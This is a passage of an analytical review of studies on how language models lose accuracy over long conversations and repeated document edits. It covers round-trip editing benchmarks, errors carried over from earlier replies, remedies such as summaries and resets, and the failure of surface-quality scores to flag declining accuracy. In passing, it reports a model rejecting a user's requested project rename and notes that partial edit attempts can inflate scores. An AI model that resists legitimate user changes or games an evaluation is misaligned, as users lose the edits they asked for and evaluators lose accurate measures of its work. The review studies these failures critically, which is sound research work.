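reconstruction score = sim(s, ŝ)

where sim runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that nothing of substance has changed. Laban and colleagues report it as a percentage. The next pair of edits starts from ŝ instead of s, so any damage carries over. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

Each field has its own program for calculating similarity. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. A recipe that lost all its tips and nothing else would score 80%, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that one word in four is wrong.

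In DELEGATE-52, every edit takes place in a new session that contains only the current files and the instruction, so conversation history can't cause any loss. Errors carry over from one edit to the next through the files. This is evidence that errors accumulate in a piece of work, but it doesn't test whether a model gets worse during a chat. In a chat, the original would often still be in the history, and the model could in principle use it to restore lost material, though the extra text could also make its edits worse.

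The table gives reconstruction scores for seven of the 19 models. The last column is the score each model would have after ten round trips if every trip lost content at the same rate as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
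| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 14 |

The three best models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Models did much better on Python code, where 17 of the 19 scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Laban and colleagues consider a model with that score ready to work in a field unsupervised. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with code and highly structured files than with ordinary prose.

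### How the loss builds up

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content after one round trip and 80.9% after ten. Had it lost content at a constant rate, it would have kept 72% after ten (0.968¹⁰). The other models in the table also lost less than they would have at a constant rate.

Differences between documents can explain part of the slowdown. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 6.4% of what remains on each round trip. The average is 96.8% after one round trip, as for Gemini, and about 76% after ten. The decline slows because the documents that lose nothing make up a growing share of what is left. Most document sets also have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some edits are repeated, and the repeats may do less new damage.

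Laban and colleagues had models perform the same pair of edits ten times. GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. They conclude that varying the edits causes most of the loss, because each new type of edit introduces its own errors.

Some of that gap would appear even if the edits had no effect on one another. Suppose nine of ten edits are harmless and the tenth destroys 40% of the document the first time a model performs it. Every varied sequence includes the harmful edit and ends with 60% of the document intact. If each sequence instead repeats a single edit, only one in ten ends at 60%, and the average is 96%.

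A short test can be misleading. GPT 5 led Kimi K2.5 by 0.4 points after one round trip but trailed it by 15.8 after ten. Most of the loss comes from large, infrequent drops, and one round trip includes too few of them to distinguish the two models. Laban and colleagues call a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures account for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. In the first round trip, 14.9% of GPT 5's runs had one, compared with 18.5% of Kimi's. By the end, 71.5% of GPT 5's runs had had at least one, compared with 61.3% of Kimi's, and GPT 5 had lost more points per run to them.

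Checking the first few edits would give a user some warning of a slow, even decline, but a critical failure can ruin part of the document after several clean edits.

The effects of document length and unneeded files also start small and grow with repeated edits. After one round trip, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3% with documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1% with documents of 10,000 tokens. After ten, it scored 91.4% and 59.9%. Removing the unneeded files raised its score by only 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 after ten. In a run of 100 edits, its losses slowed but did not stop, and its score ended at 58.7%.

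Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which let a model change one line instead of writing out the whole document again. After 20 edits, scores were about 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them, and 3 points lower for GPT 5.4. The models mostly rewrote the files anyway, and using the tools made them read two to five times as much input.

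### Limits of the round-trip method

A round trip doesn't show which of its two edits caused an error, or whether the first edit was done well. A model could do half of what the instruction asked, reverse that half correctly and get a perfect score. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 check 12,409 edits for such shortcuts. It classed 93.8% of the edits as full or partial attempts, with partial attempts making up 16.7% of all edits, so the scores may be slightly too high.

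The set-up is also harsher than much real work because nobody checks the document between edits or asks for a correction. Users seldom ask for a change and then its exact reversal, and the method can't cover changes that have no exact inverse, such as improving a report's style.

Microsoft Research responded to debate about its paper with a reply, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). The reply describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure whether a task succeeds or a user is satisfied. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, and that the paper's own set-up with tools was simple. These points are fair, but Microsoft Research offers no measurements from a commercial system to show how much damage such safeguards prevent. The reply puts the loss for strong models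 at 19% to 34%. That range fits the best five models in the experiment, while the better-known 25% is the average for the best three.

The figures are also likely to be out of date. In the experiment, the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for the version of GPT-4o tested to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, which came 16 months later. Results on HalluHard also improved, but by less. Without reasoning or web search, GPT-5 failed on 71.8% of its claims and replies, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, failed on 58.8%. Models from late 2026 probably lose less than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but it is hard to guess how much less from a benchmark on which short and long results can differ so much.

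### Damage that leaves the document looking complete

The kind of damage also changes as models improve. Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the entries in a ledger, before and after editing. Missing elements made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. A user may well notice that a ledger has shrunk by half, but would have to check it against the original to find several wrong amounts in a ledger with the right number of entries.

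This makes it plausible that the errors of better models are harder for people to see, but Laban and colleagues did not show the documents to readers or rate the quality of the prose. They did test whether automatic measures could detect the damage, by comparing their own scores for 9,851 reconstructed documents with those of several general-purpose measures. One measure used GPT 5.4 to rate, from 0 to 100, how closely each document matched the original in meaning. Others counted shared characters or words, or compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

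GPT 5.4 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.634. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, about 40%. Among documents within 20% of the original's length, the correlation was 0.474, or about 22% of the variance. The paper's statement that general-purpose measures explain at most 25% of the variance applies only to this harder group, which is a little under half of the sample. This group matters more, though, because a simple length count would catch many of the failures in the rest.

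Measures that count shared characters or words tended to penalise harmless changes, such as a new order or format. Model judges and embeddings tended to give high scores to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors. These high scores are direct evidence of masking, provided that Laban and colleagues' own scores are right about which documents were damaged. However, this evidence applies only to individual documents, as Laban and colleagues did not report whether the judge's ratings stayed level over the 20 edits while the reconstruction scores fell.

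## Experiments that change what the model sees of the conversation

Because the application resends the history with every message, researchers can edit that history, keep the user's request fixed, and check whether the model's new reply is better. If removing the model's earlier replies helps, something about those replies was doing harm. If removing only the mistakes in them helps, the mistakes were the problem. If repeating the user's requirements is enough, the model had trouble combining details from different messages.

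*ThReadMed-QA* included a test of this kind using the physicians' answers, which mostly failed to restore the scores. Şenol also removes replies and tries a verified summary of the task's state, measuring both coherence and accuracy.

### Real chats with most of the history removed

Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations of five to ten turns from two public collections of chat logs. They had GPT-5.2 and three small open models answer each user message after the first, given each of five versions of the conversation history.

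| Version | Earlier user messages | Earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | all | all, in full |
| Summaries | all | one sentence each |
| Last turn only | the latest | the latest |
| Replies omitted | all | a placeholder |
| Nothing | none | none |

One-sentence summaries often matched the full history and sometimes beat it. They were comparable to it on staying on topic for all four models, and on quality for three. Keeping only the last turn was comparable for the same number of models on each measure. Omitting the replies was comparable on topic for two models and on quality for one, and deleting everything was never comparable. Huang and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting results as comparable even when their confidence intervals were up to 10 percentage points apart.

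So little history is enough partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense on their own. A long history can also distract the model. One user asked for a function to split a table of texts into segments, and the reply ran to 36,000 characters. Three turns later, the user asked for a different function. With the full history, the model adapted the old code and never produced the function the user wanted, but with summaries it produced the right one.

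GPT-5 judged the replies, and its verdicts on quality mix correctness with fluency, so a win for summaries could mean fewer errors or just more fluent replies. Replies were also about 25% shorter with summaries, and Qwen3-4B could write at most 1,024 tokens, including its reasoning. According to GPT-5, some of Qwen3-4B's replies stopped mid-sentence, so summaries could win simply because shorter replies were more likely to fit within the limit. One of the researchers checked 80 verdicts and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74.

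In the main experiment, the earlier replies also came from whichever chatbot the user had originally talked to, not from the model being tested. When Huang and colleagues put each model's own replies in the history, two of the open models did better without them, but Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, still gave better answers on balance with them. This version is still imperfect because the user's messages responded to the original chatbot, so a complaint that "the second one is not working" might refer to something the new model never wrote.

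One test used 103 of Laban and Hayashi's split mathematics problems, which don't need a judge because each has one right answer. Omitting the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. The prompt for this version still told the model to focus only on the latest message, which should make it harder to combine details from earlier messages. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail in an early reply and built on it for several turns.

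### Errors that carry over

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, made-up details and habits of style that carry over from an earlier reply into a later one. In their main example, GPT-5.2 writes code that plots similar records in clusters. The code uses a method called UMAP and measures similarity by Jaccard distance, which suits yes-or-no data. The user then writes, "Use TSNE instead", naming another method for such plots. The model converts the code and keeps the Jaccard setting when it can see its earlier replies, but writes new code without the setting when it can't.

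According to Huang and colleagues, the standard software for t-SNE can't handle that setting, so they count it as a bug. The judge gave the two versions 3 and 8 out of 10. But the model may have kept the setting on purpose, since the data were still yes-or-no and the converted code changes another option to fit the distance measure.

A second example better fits the complaint about fluent but wrong replies. A user asks Qwen3-4B for a research paper on novels with child narrators, and the model includes *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, both narrated by adults. The user then pastes in an essay that mentions neither novel and asks for a polished abstract. The model lists both novels among the texts studied. It mentions neither when its earlier replies are omitted from the conversation. The abstract with the error has the academic tone the user wanted, and only a reader who knows the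 novels would spot the mistake.

Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as another model judge, found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14%), across 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common kind, GPT-5.2 kept following an earlier reply instead of the latest instruction. The researchers reviewed only some of the flagged cases by hand.

To test whether any text of the same length would have the same effect, they replaced the earlier replies in 96 flagged cases with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The pollution vanished in all 96. This result is close to guaranteed, because random text contains no earlier mistake for the model to repeat. If the extra length caused new errors, the judge wouldn't count them as pollution. Some of the flagged errors would probably also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history.

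### Planted errors in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate the effects of length and error more cleanly. They give the model a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the result. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

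To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with prepared ones in the same format. They set the share of these replies that had wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. A reply counts as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the last prepared total is 61 when it should be 52, and the next word is worth −5, the correct reply is 56.

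When the history contained no errors, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which must be an effect of length or the number of turns. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, although the history stayed about the same length. This second effect is self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from training on next-word prediction, since the most likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes is another mistake.

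Larger models overcame the effect of conversation length but not the effect of earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as more errors were planted in it.

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models tested. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, makes a model less likely to continue patterns in its context. It may also be because these models drop their earlier reasoning from the history and reason about each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove self-conditioning. Telling models to recheck the earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks filled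 the context window sooner and sometimes contained new arithmetic errors.

Self-conditioning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the losses on split tasks. Laban and Hayashi found that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models when instructions arrived in pieces. If reasoning protects these two models from self-conditioning, as it did Qwen3, something else must cause their losses. A premature answer can mislead a model in ways that a wrong number in a list of totals cannot, for example by suggesting what the task is.

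Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, but admitted that these judgements are subjective. The main experiment cannot measure fluency, because most of the replies are just numbers.

### How small error rates add up

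Sinha and colleagues also calculate how long a run a model can complete without a mistake. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the run. The chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. To find the run length at which the model succeeds half the time, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

pⁿ = 0.5

n · ln p = ln 0.5

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

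For p = 0.99, this gives −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it gives about 693. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it makes the run ten times as long.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, but in the running-total task p fell over the turns. Self-conditioning doesn't affect this run length, because it requires an error in the history, and by then the run has already failed. Self-conditioning matters when people or models can repair a mistake, as in most real work, because each mistake left in the history makes further ones more likely.

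### Remedies as evidence about causes

A remedy that works may also show what went wrong. Laban and Hayashi introduced two simple remedies that repeat the user's information and leave the old replies in place. A recapitulation repeats it once, in the last message, while the other method repeats everything the user has said so far at every turn. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) compares both with a third method, its own, which restarts the conversation when the model seems uncertain. The table gives average scores over five of Laban and Hayashi's tasks.

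| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Pieces over several turns | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| Everything repeated at each turn | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Everything repeated at the end | 57.7 | 66.3 |
| ERGO | 71.8 | 75.6 |

A final recapitulation puts every detail in the last message, but it recovers only about half the loss (45% for GPT-4o-mini and 54% for GPT-4o). Scattered information therefore doesn't seem to be the whole problem. The main remaining difference from the single message is the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers, so that earlier material probably causes the rest of the loss. This agrees with the partial recovery that Huang and colleagues got by omitting replies.

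Repeating everything at each turn recovered only 33% and 22% of the loss, less than a single recapitulation did. It should have worked best if the main cause were models forgetting details between turns. This result and the poor result of Liu and colleagues' running summary both suggest that forgetting is not the main cause, although the repetition also lengthens the history, which may cancel some of the benefit. A single recapitulation is hard to use in practice, because there is no way to know in advance which message will be the user's last.

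ERGO relies on entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. ERGO averages entropy over each reply and compares the average with that of the previous reply. If the average has risen by more than a threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages as one request and answers it in a new conversation. The exchange then continues in that new conversation.

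Success would suggest that a jump in uncertainty marks when a model gets lost. It wouldn't show why the model gets lost, because a reset gathers the details, removes the old replies and shortens the input all at once.

The results are also doubtful. GPT-4o triggered one reset for every 51 pieces of information, and an average problem has about six pieces, so resets can have occurred in at most about 12% of the problems. Even if each reset turned certain failure into a perfect score, the average would rise by at most about 12 points, but the reported gain is 24. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 27.5 points is also larger than its resets could produce. Khalid and colleagues took their baseline scores from Laban and Hayashi instead of rerunning those conversations, and a difference between the two set-ups may explain much of the gain.

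A smaller comparison is fairer because Khalid and colleagues ran all three versions themselves. On the actions task, Llama 3.1 8B gained 12.5 points with resets triggered by entropy, 8.5 with resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 with random resets. The entropy version also used the fewest resets. This supports the idea that the timing of resets matters, but the test had only 50 problems per task.

Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, propose a different cause, which is that a plain history doesn't show the model which messages matter. Their method keeps the whole history and labels each of the user's details as "confirmed" or "uncertain" according to its estimated relevance. Scores rose for all three models on all three tasks. But the method presents all the details together at the final turn, much as a recapitulation does, so we can't tell from a comparison with an ordinary split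 conversation whether the labels helped.

The method's worked example casts doubt on the labels. In a dance class of 20 students, 20% choose contemporary dance, 25% of the rest choose jazz, and the remainder choose hip-hop. The question is what percentage chose hip-hop. The answer is 60%, whatever the size of the class. The method labels the class size "confirmed" and both the question and the statement that the remainder chose hip-hop "uncertain". If the model does better with such labels, it is unlikely to be because they weight the information correctly.

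### Tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours

Any general claim that models get worse over long stretches of their own work must be consistent with the fact that they now complete very long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the evaluation nonprofit METR, report that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour. The tasks are largely software work with checkable answers.

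The hours measure human work, not the model's running time or number of turns. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, fits a curve relating a model's success rate to that time, and finds the task length at which the success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the model's time horizon. The trend is more certain than the hours themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

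Suppose, for illustration, that a 27-hour task consists of 1,620 independent one-minute steps and that a single mistake ruins it. By the formula above, a model would need to get 99.957% of the steps right to succeed half the time, which is about one mistake in 2,300 steps. Either models are that reliable, or they find and repair their mistakes. The second seems more likely, since real programming allows repairs, unlike the running-total task.

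Written reasoning probably contributes a lot. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning. The tasks were different and the estimate is rough, so the gap between this estimate and 27 hours doesn't measure what reasoning adds.

Files could help by letting a model reread the current work instead of relying on its earlier description of it. But files can also preserve errors, and in DELEGATE-52, four GPT models did slightly worse with tools for reading and writing files than without them. Tests that the model can run seem more promising, because a failed test exposes a mistake that would otherwise stay in the history as if it were correct. To measure how much each helps, researchers would have to repeat the same long tasks with the files or the test results withheld.

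Checkable answers may matter even if the model never sees them during the task, because developers can use them in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify an answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

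Everyday work may resemble those tasks more than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use models. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These are projections rather than METR's measurements, and some of the staff's requests may have been impossible. But a gap this large suggests that much of the 27 hours is due to clear goals and checkable answers, which a long chat about a workshop or a contract often lacks.

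## Studies that measure accuracy and surface quality in the same conversations

Few studies measure accuracy and surface quality in the same replies, turn after turn. Şenol comes closest, with two experiments that track accuracy alongside three scores calculated from the text of the replies. None of these scores measures fluency, but a company could calculate them without knowing the right answers, so a quality dashboard might show scores like these.

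### Short problems with and without the model's own replies

The first experiment used 48 of Laban and Hayashi's split mathematics problems, each divided into four to nine pieces. Three models replied after every piece, once given the whole conversation and once given only the user's messages. Each reply had to end with either a number or a statement that the model needed more information. The table gives the share of problems with a correct final answer.

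| Model | User's messages only | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 0.688 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.958 | 0.854 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.354 | 0.063 |

In 34 cases across the three models, a model solved a problem only without its earlier replies, and in 5 cases it solved one only with them. The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance.

Mistral's failures look different from the premature answers that Laban and Hayashi describe. When its earlier replies were in the context, it tended to keep generating requests for more information after the last piece had arrived, perhaps because it was continuing the pattern of those replies. A user would notice at once that there was no answer, so these failures are not examples of a convincing wrong reply.

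### Three scores that need no answer key

Şenol calculated two of the scores from several replies that a model wrote to the same input. Consistency is the share of pairs of replies that give the same final answer. Stability is how similar the replies are in wording and meaning, as measured by BERTScore, which compares texts through their embeddings. The third score, coherence, falls as contradictions between neighbouring steps of a reply become more likely.

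Suppose a ledger opens at €500. The user records €120 for paper, then a refund of €40, then €60 for ink, and asks for the balance, which is €360. But when the refund came in, the model subtracted it instead of adding it and gave the balance as €340. Three replies to the last question might read:

- "The balance was €340. Subtracting €60 for ink leaves €280."
- "The balance was €340. Subtracting €60 leaves €280."
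- "The previous balance was €340. Subtracting €60 for ink leaves €280."

All three replies give the same answer, so consistency is 1. Their wording is nearly identical, so stability is close to 1. Each subtraction follows from the sentence before it, so coherence should also be close to 1. Yet every reply is wrong by €80. If two of the replies had gone back to the start and reached €360, only one pair in three would agree and consistency would fall to 0.33, even though two of the three replies would be correct.

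A high stability score is not evidence of good prose either, because three copies of the same clumsy sentence would get full marks.

In the 48 mathematics problems, none of the scores from before the last piece arrived was detectably correlated with whether the final answer was wrong. The correlations were between −0.05 and 0.02 after adjusting for model, turn and input length. Consistency could be scored in only the 29 problems with at least two replies that contained an answer, so a weak link remains possible.

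### A hundred turns with an exact answer at every turn

The second experiment used purpose-built conversations of 100 turns about a budget, stock in several warehouses, liquids in laboratory containers or a chain of project milestones. Each message reported new events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asked one question. A program tracked the true state and calculated the right answer.

Şenol first used single questions to determine what was easy or hard for each model. Easy questions were ones the model got right about 75% to 92% of the time. Some conversations stayed at one level of difficulty and others changed level on a schedule. Each of the three models went through 30 conversations in two versions, one with the full history and one with only the new message and a verified state summary, which is the correct current state as calculated by the program.

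| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions can't explain the collapse. In conversations that stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary. Şenol also compared equally difficult questions within each conversation and found accuracy 0.118 lower in the second half than in the first. That comparison understates the loss because most of the drop had happened by turn 20.

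But the work behind each answer grows even if the question stays the same. A balance at turn 80 can depend on dozens of earlier events, and even a small error rate per event adds up over that many. Accuracy could therefore collapse even if the model handled each event as well at turn 80 as at turn 1. With the summary, the program has already done the arithmetic.

The summary also shortens the input and removes the model's old replies, so the experiment can't show which of the three changes helped. It has no version with only the user's messages, which would have isolated the effect of the replies. As a remedy, the summary worked very well, raising accuracy by 0.52 to 0.59 over the whole conversation, depending on the model. At turn 100, it cut the input from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. A summary written by the model itself would probably help less, since it could contain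 the model's own mistakes.

The evidence on divergence comes from GPT-4o-mini with the full conversation history. The budget allowed repeated replies throughout for this model only, so the other models lack complete figures for consistency and stability.

| Score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

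Accuracy lost 87% of its starting value, consistency 19% and coherence 13%, while stability rose. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose as accuracy halved. A company that tracked stability would have seen a small improvement while the model went from mostly right to almost always wrong. This is direct evidence that automatic scores for surface quality can mask a loss of accuracy.

The coherence figures are harder to interpret. A score of 0.54 in the first five turns implies an average 46% probability of contradiction between neighbouring steps, even though most answers in those turns were right. A ledger's balance changes as entries are added, so the classifier may have labelled "the balance is €380" followed by "the balance is €420" as a contradiction. If so, the score was mostly noise from the start and probably could not have tracked accuracy.

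Şenol writes that coherence and stability both moved in the wrong direction, meaning upward, but coherence fell slightly in these conversations. Both did rise for GPT-4o-mini in a separate analysis of the mathematics problems, which put finished conversations in a sequence, first those without the model's replies and then those with them. Because that analysis compares two kinds of conversation, it doesn't show a change over turns.

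Nobody rated the prose in either experiment. The rise in stability shows only that the model's replies to the same message became more alike. All the tasks have exact answers, and the models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger open model, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on the hardest questions to be included, so testing a leading model the same way would require harder questions.

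### Why the early warnings failed

A company running a chat assistant can't see when accuracy drops, but it might hope some other score drops before it does. Şenol tested this by averaging each score over the last 20 turns and sounding an alarm when the average moved too far. He set the thresholds so that no more than 5% of conversations with steady difficulty should trigger an alarm. To count as an early warning, a score's alarm also had to sound before the accuracy alarm, and to do so across models.

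With the full history, accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns, before the monitor had a normal period for comparison. It also collapsed in the steady conversations that were supposed to define normal. In most set-ups, no accuracy threshold kept false alarms under 5%. The other scores detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty.

The verified summary removed this collapse and left only the scheduled changes, but the results were still poor. For Llama, a coherence rule developed on GPT-4o-mini flagged 11 of the 18 conversations with a change and 6 of the 12 without one. For Gemma, it flagged 16 of the 18 with a change and 3 of the 12 without one.

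Part of the problem was that the monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a version without this delay that compared each score with its level in the first 30 turns. Depending on the model, accuracy scores now triggered an alarm in 13 to 15 of the 18 conversations with a change, and coherence scores did so in 5 to 8. In the 14 conversations where both scores triggered alarms, the coherence alarm came first only four times.

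Even a monitor that knew the right answers would miss small drops, because 20 right-or-wrong results are a small sample. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy, δ, that a simple threshold can reliably catch. If accuracy is p₀ before the drop and p₁ after it, W is the number of turns in the window and m is the number of conversations pooled, then

δ ≥ (z₁₋α · σ₀ + z_β · σ₁) / √(m·W), where σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)).

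The z values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the drop, they are 1.645 and 0.842. Suppose accuracy starts at 0.80, so σ₀ is 0.40. If it falls to 0.56, σ₁ is about 0.50. For one conversation with a window of 20 turns,

δ ≥ (1.645 × 0.40 + 0.842 × 0.50) / √20 = 1.08 / 4.47 ≈ 0.24.

A fall from 80% to 56% is therefore about the smallest detectable in one conversation. Pooling six conversations replaces √20 with √120 and lowers the smallest detectable fall to about 10 percentage points.

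These figures assume that the monitor checks only once. Checking at every turn creates more chances of a false alarm, and correcting for 67 checks raises the limits to 0.38 and 0.15. The formula also treats each turn as independent, which is optimistic because one mistake in a ledger can spoil many later answers. In simulations, the detectors from the experiment needed accuracy to drop by about 0.5 to detect the change in a single conversation, but the scheduled changes in difficulty lowered it by only 0.1 to 0.3. The collapse with the full history was large enough to detect but came too early.

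The experiments leave out one promising signal, the token entropy that ERGO uses to decide when to restart a conversation. Khalid and colleagues checked whether entropy was just a stand-in for the length of a reply. In Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, turn-to-turn changes in entropy and length were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.014), so entropy may carry information that length doesn't. But ERGO's main results concern what happens after a reset and don't establish how often a jump in entropy comes before a wrong answer.

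### A quality score that fell along with consistency

Some surface scores fall as a conversation goes wrong. In *D-SMART*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same dialogues for quality and for consistency with earlier turns. Their system stores the facts of a conversation as a network of linked statements and searches it before each reply. They compared it with ordinary models on MT-Bench-101, a collection of multi-turn test dialogues, and kept each model's own replies in its conversation history.

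GPT-4 rated quality from 1 to 10. A smaller model estimated the probability that a reply follows from the earlier conversation (P_E) and the probability that it contradicts it (P_C), which gives

consistency = (P_E − P_C + 1) / 2.

A reply that clearly follows scores 1, one that only adds something new scores about 0.5, and a clear contradiction scores 0. This measure differs from Şenol's consistency, which compares several replies to the same message.

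After about the fifth turn, both scores fell sharply for GPT-4o and most of the other comparison systems. The model judge detected the decline in the replies, which counts against the masking claim, at least for that judge and those dialogues. Later turns may also have contained harder requests, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of turns alone.

On a harder subset of the dialogues, the share of GPT-4o's replies that followed from the conversation rose from 16.7% to 52.2% with the full D-SMART system, but the judge's quality score rose only from 9.02 to 9.11. However, a good answer to a new question doesn't have to follow from anything said before, and a system that restates stored facts will score well on the first measure.

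Consistency and quality scores can also move in opposite directions. When Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the stored facts without the search procedure, its consistency rose from 0.66 to 0.70 and its quality fell from 7.80 to 5.69.

The D-SMART paper describes the ordinary models as fluent but logically flawed, but it doesn't measure fluency separately. Its evidence that D-SMART's prose stayed natural is that the system's replies shared about as many words with reference answers as other systems' replies did, but a reply can share many words with a good answer and still read badly.

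### Two hundred turns without a decline

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, expected models to perform worse over a long chat but found no such decline. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's codename. Each later message from the user contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, some of it contradicting the facts. The model then had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the facts.

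DeepSeek kept all 12 facts for 200 turns. GPT-4o kept them for 142 turns, at which point Ma and Liu stopped for lack of time. A model judge gave GPT-4o 10 out of 10 for coherence and correctness throughout, and DeepSeek's scores below 10 were mostly 8 or 9. The summaries also stayed close in meaning to an early one, with a similarity above 0.9 out of 1. Correctness and apparent quality both held steady, so good prose was not hiding a decline in correctness.

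This result seems to conflict with the collapse in Şenol's conversations because the tasks are very different. A model that repeats an unchanging codename in each summary always has a recent copy to work from, but copying the last balance from a ledger gives the wrong answer because the ledger changes at every turn.

A model can even pass the test by resisting change. When the user proposed renaming the project, GPT-4o pointed to the original codename and asked for clarification. This counted as a success, although a user in a real conversation might simply have decided to rename the project.

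Ma and Liu's estimate of about 500 tokens per turn also looks too low, since 600 words come to about 800 tokens, and 200 such messages to 160,000. GPT-4o's context window holds 128,000 tokens, and they assume that DeepSeek's is about as large. The opening facts may therefore have dropped out of DeepSeek's input before the end, in which case the model was copying them from its own summaries. That is useful behaviour, but it doesn't test how well the model reads a long history.

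### More argument and slightly more contradiction

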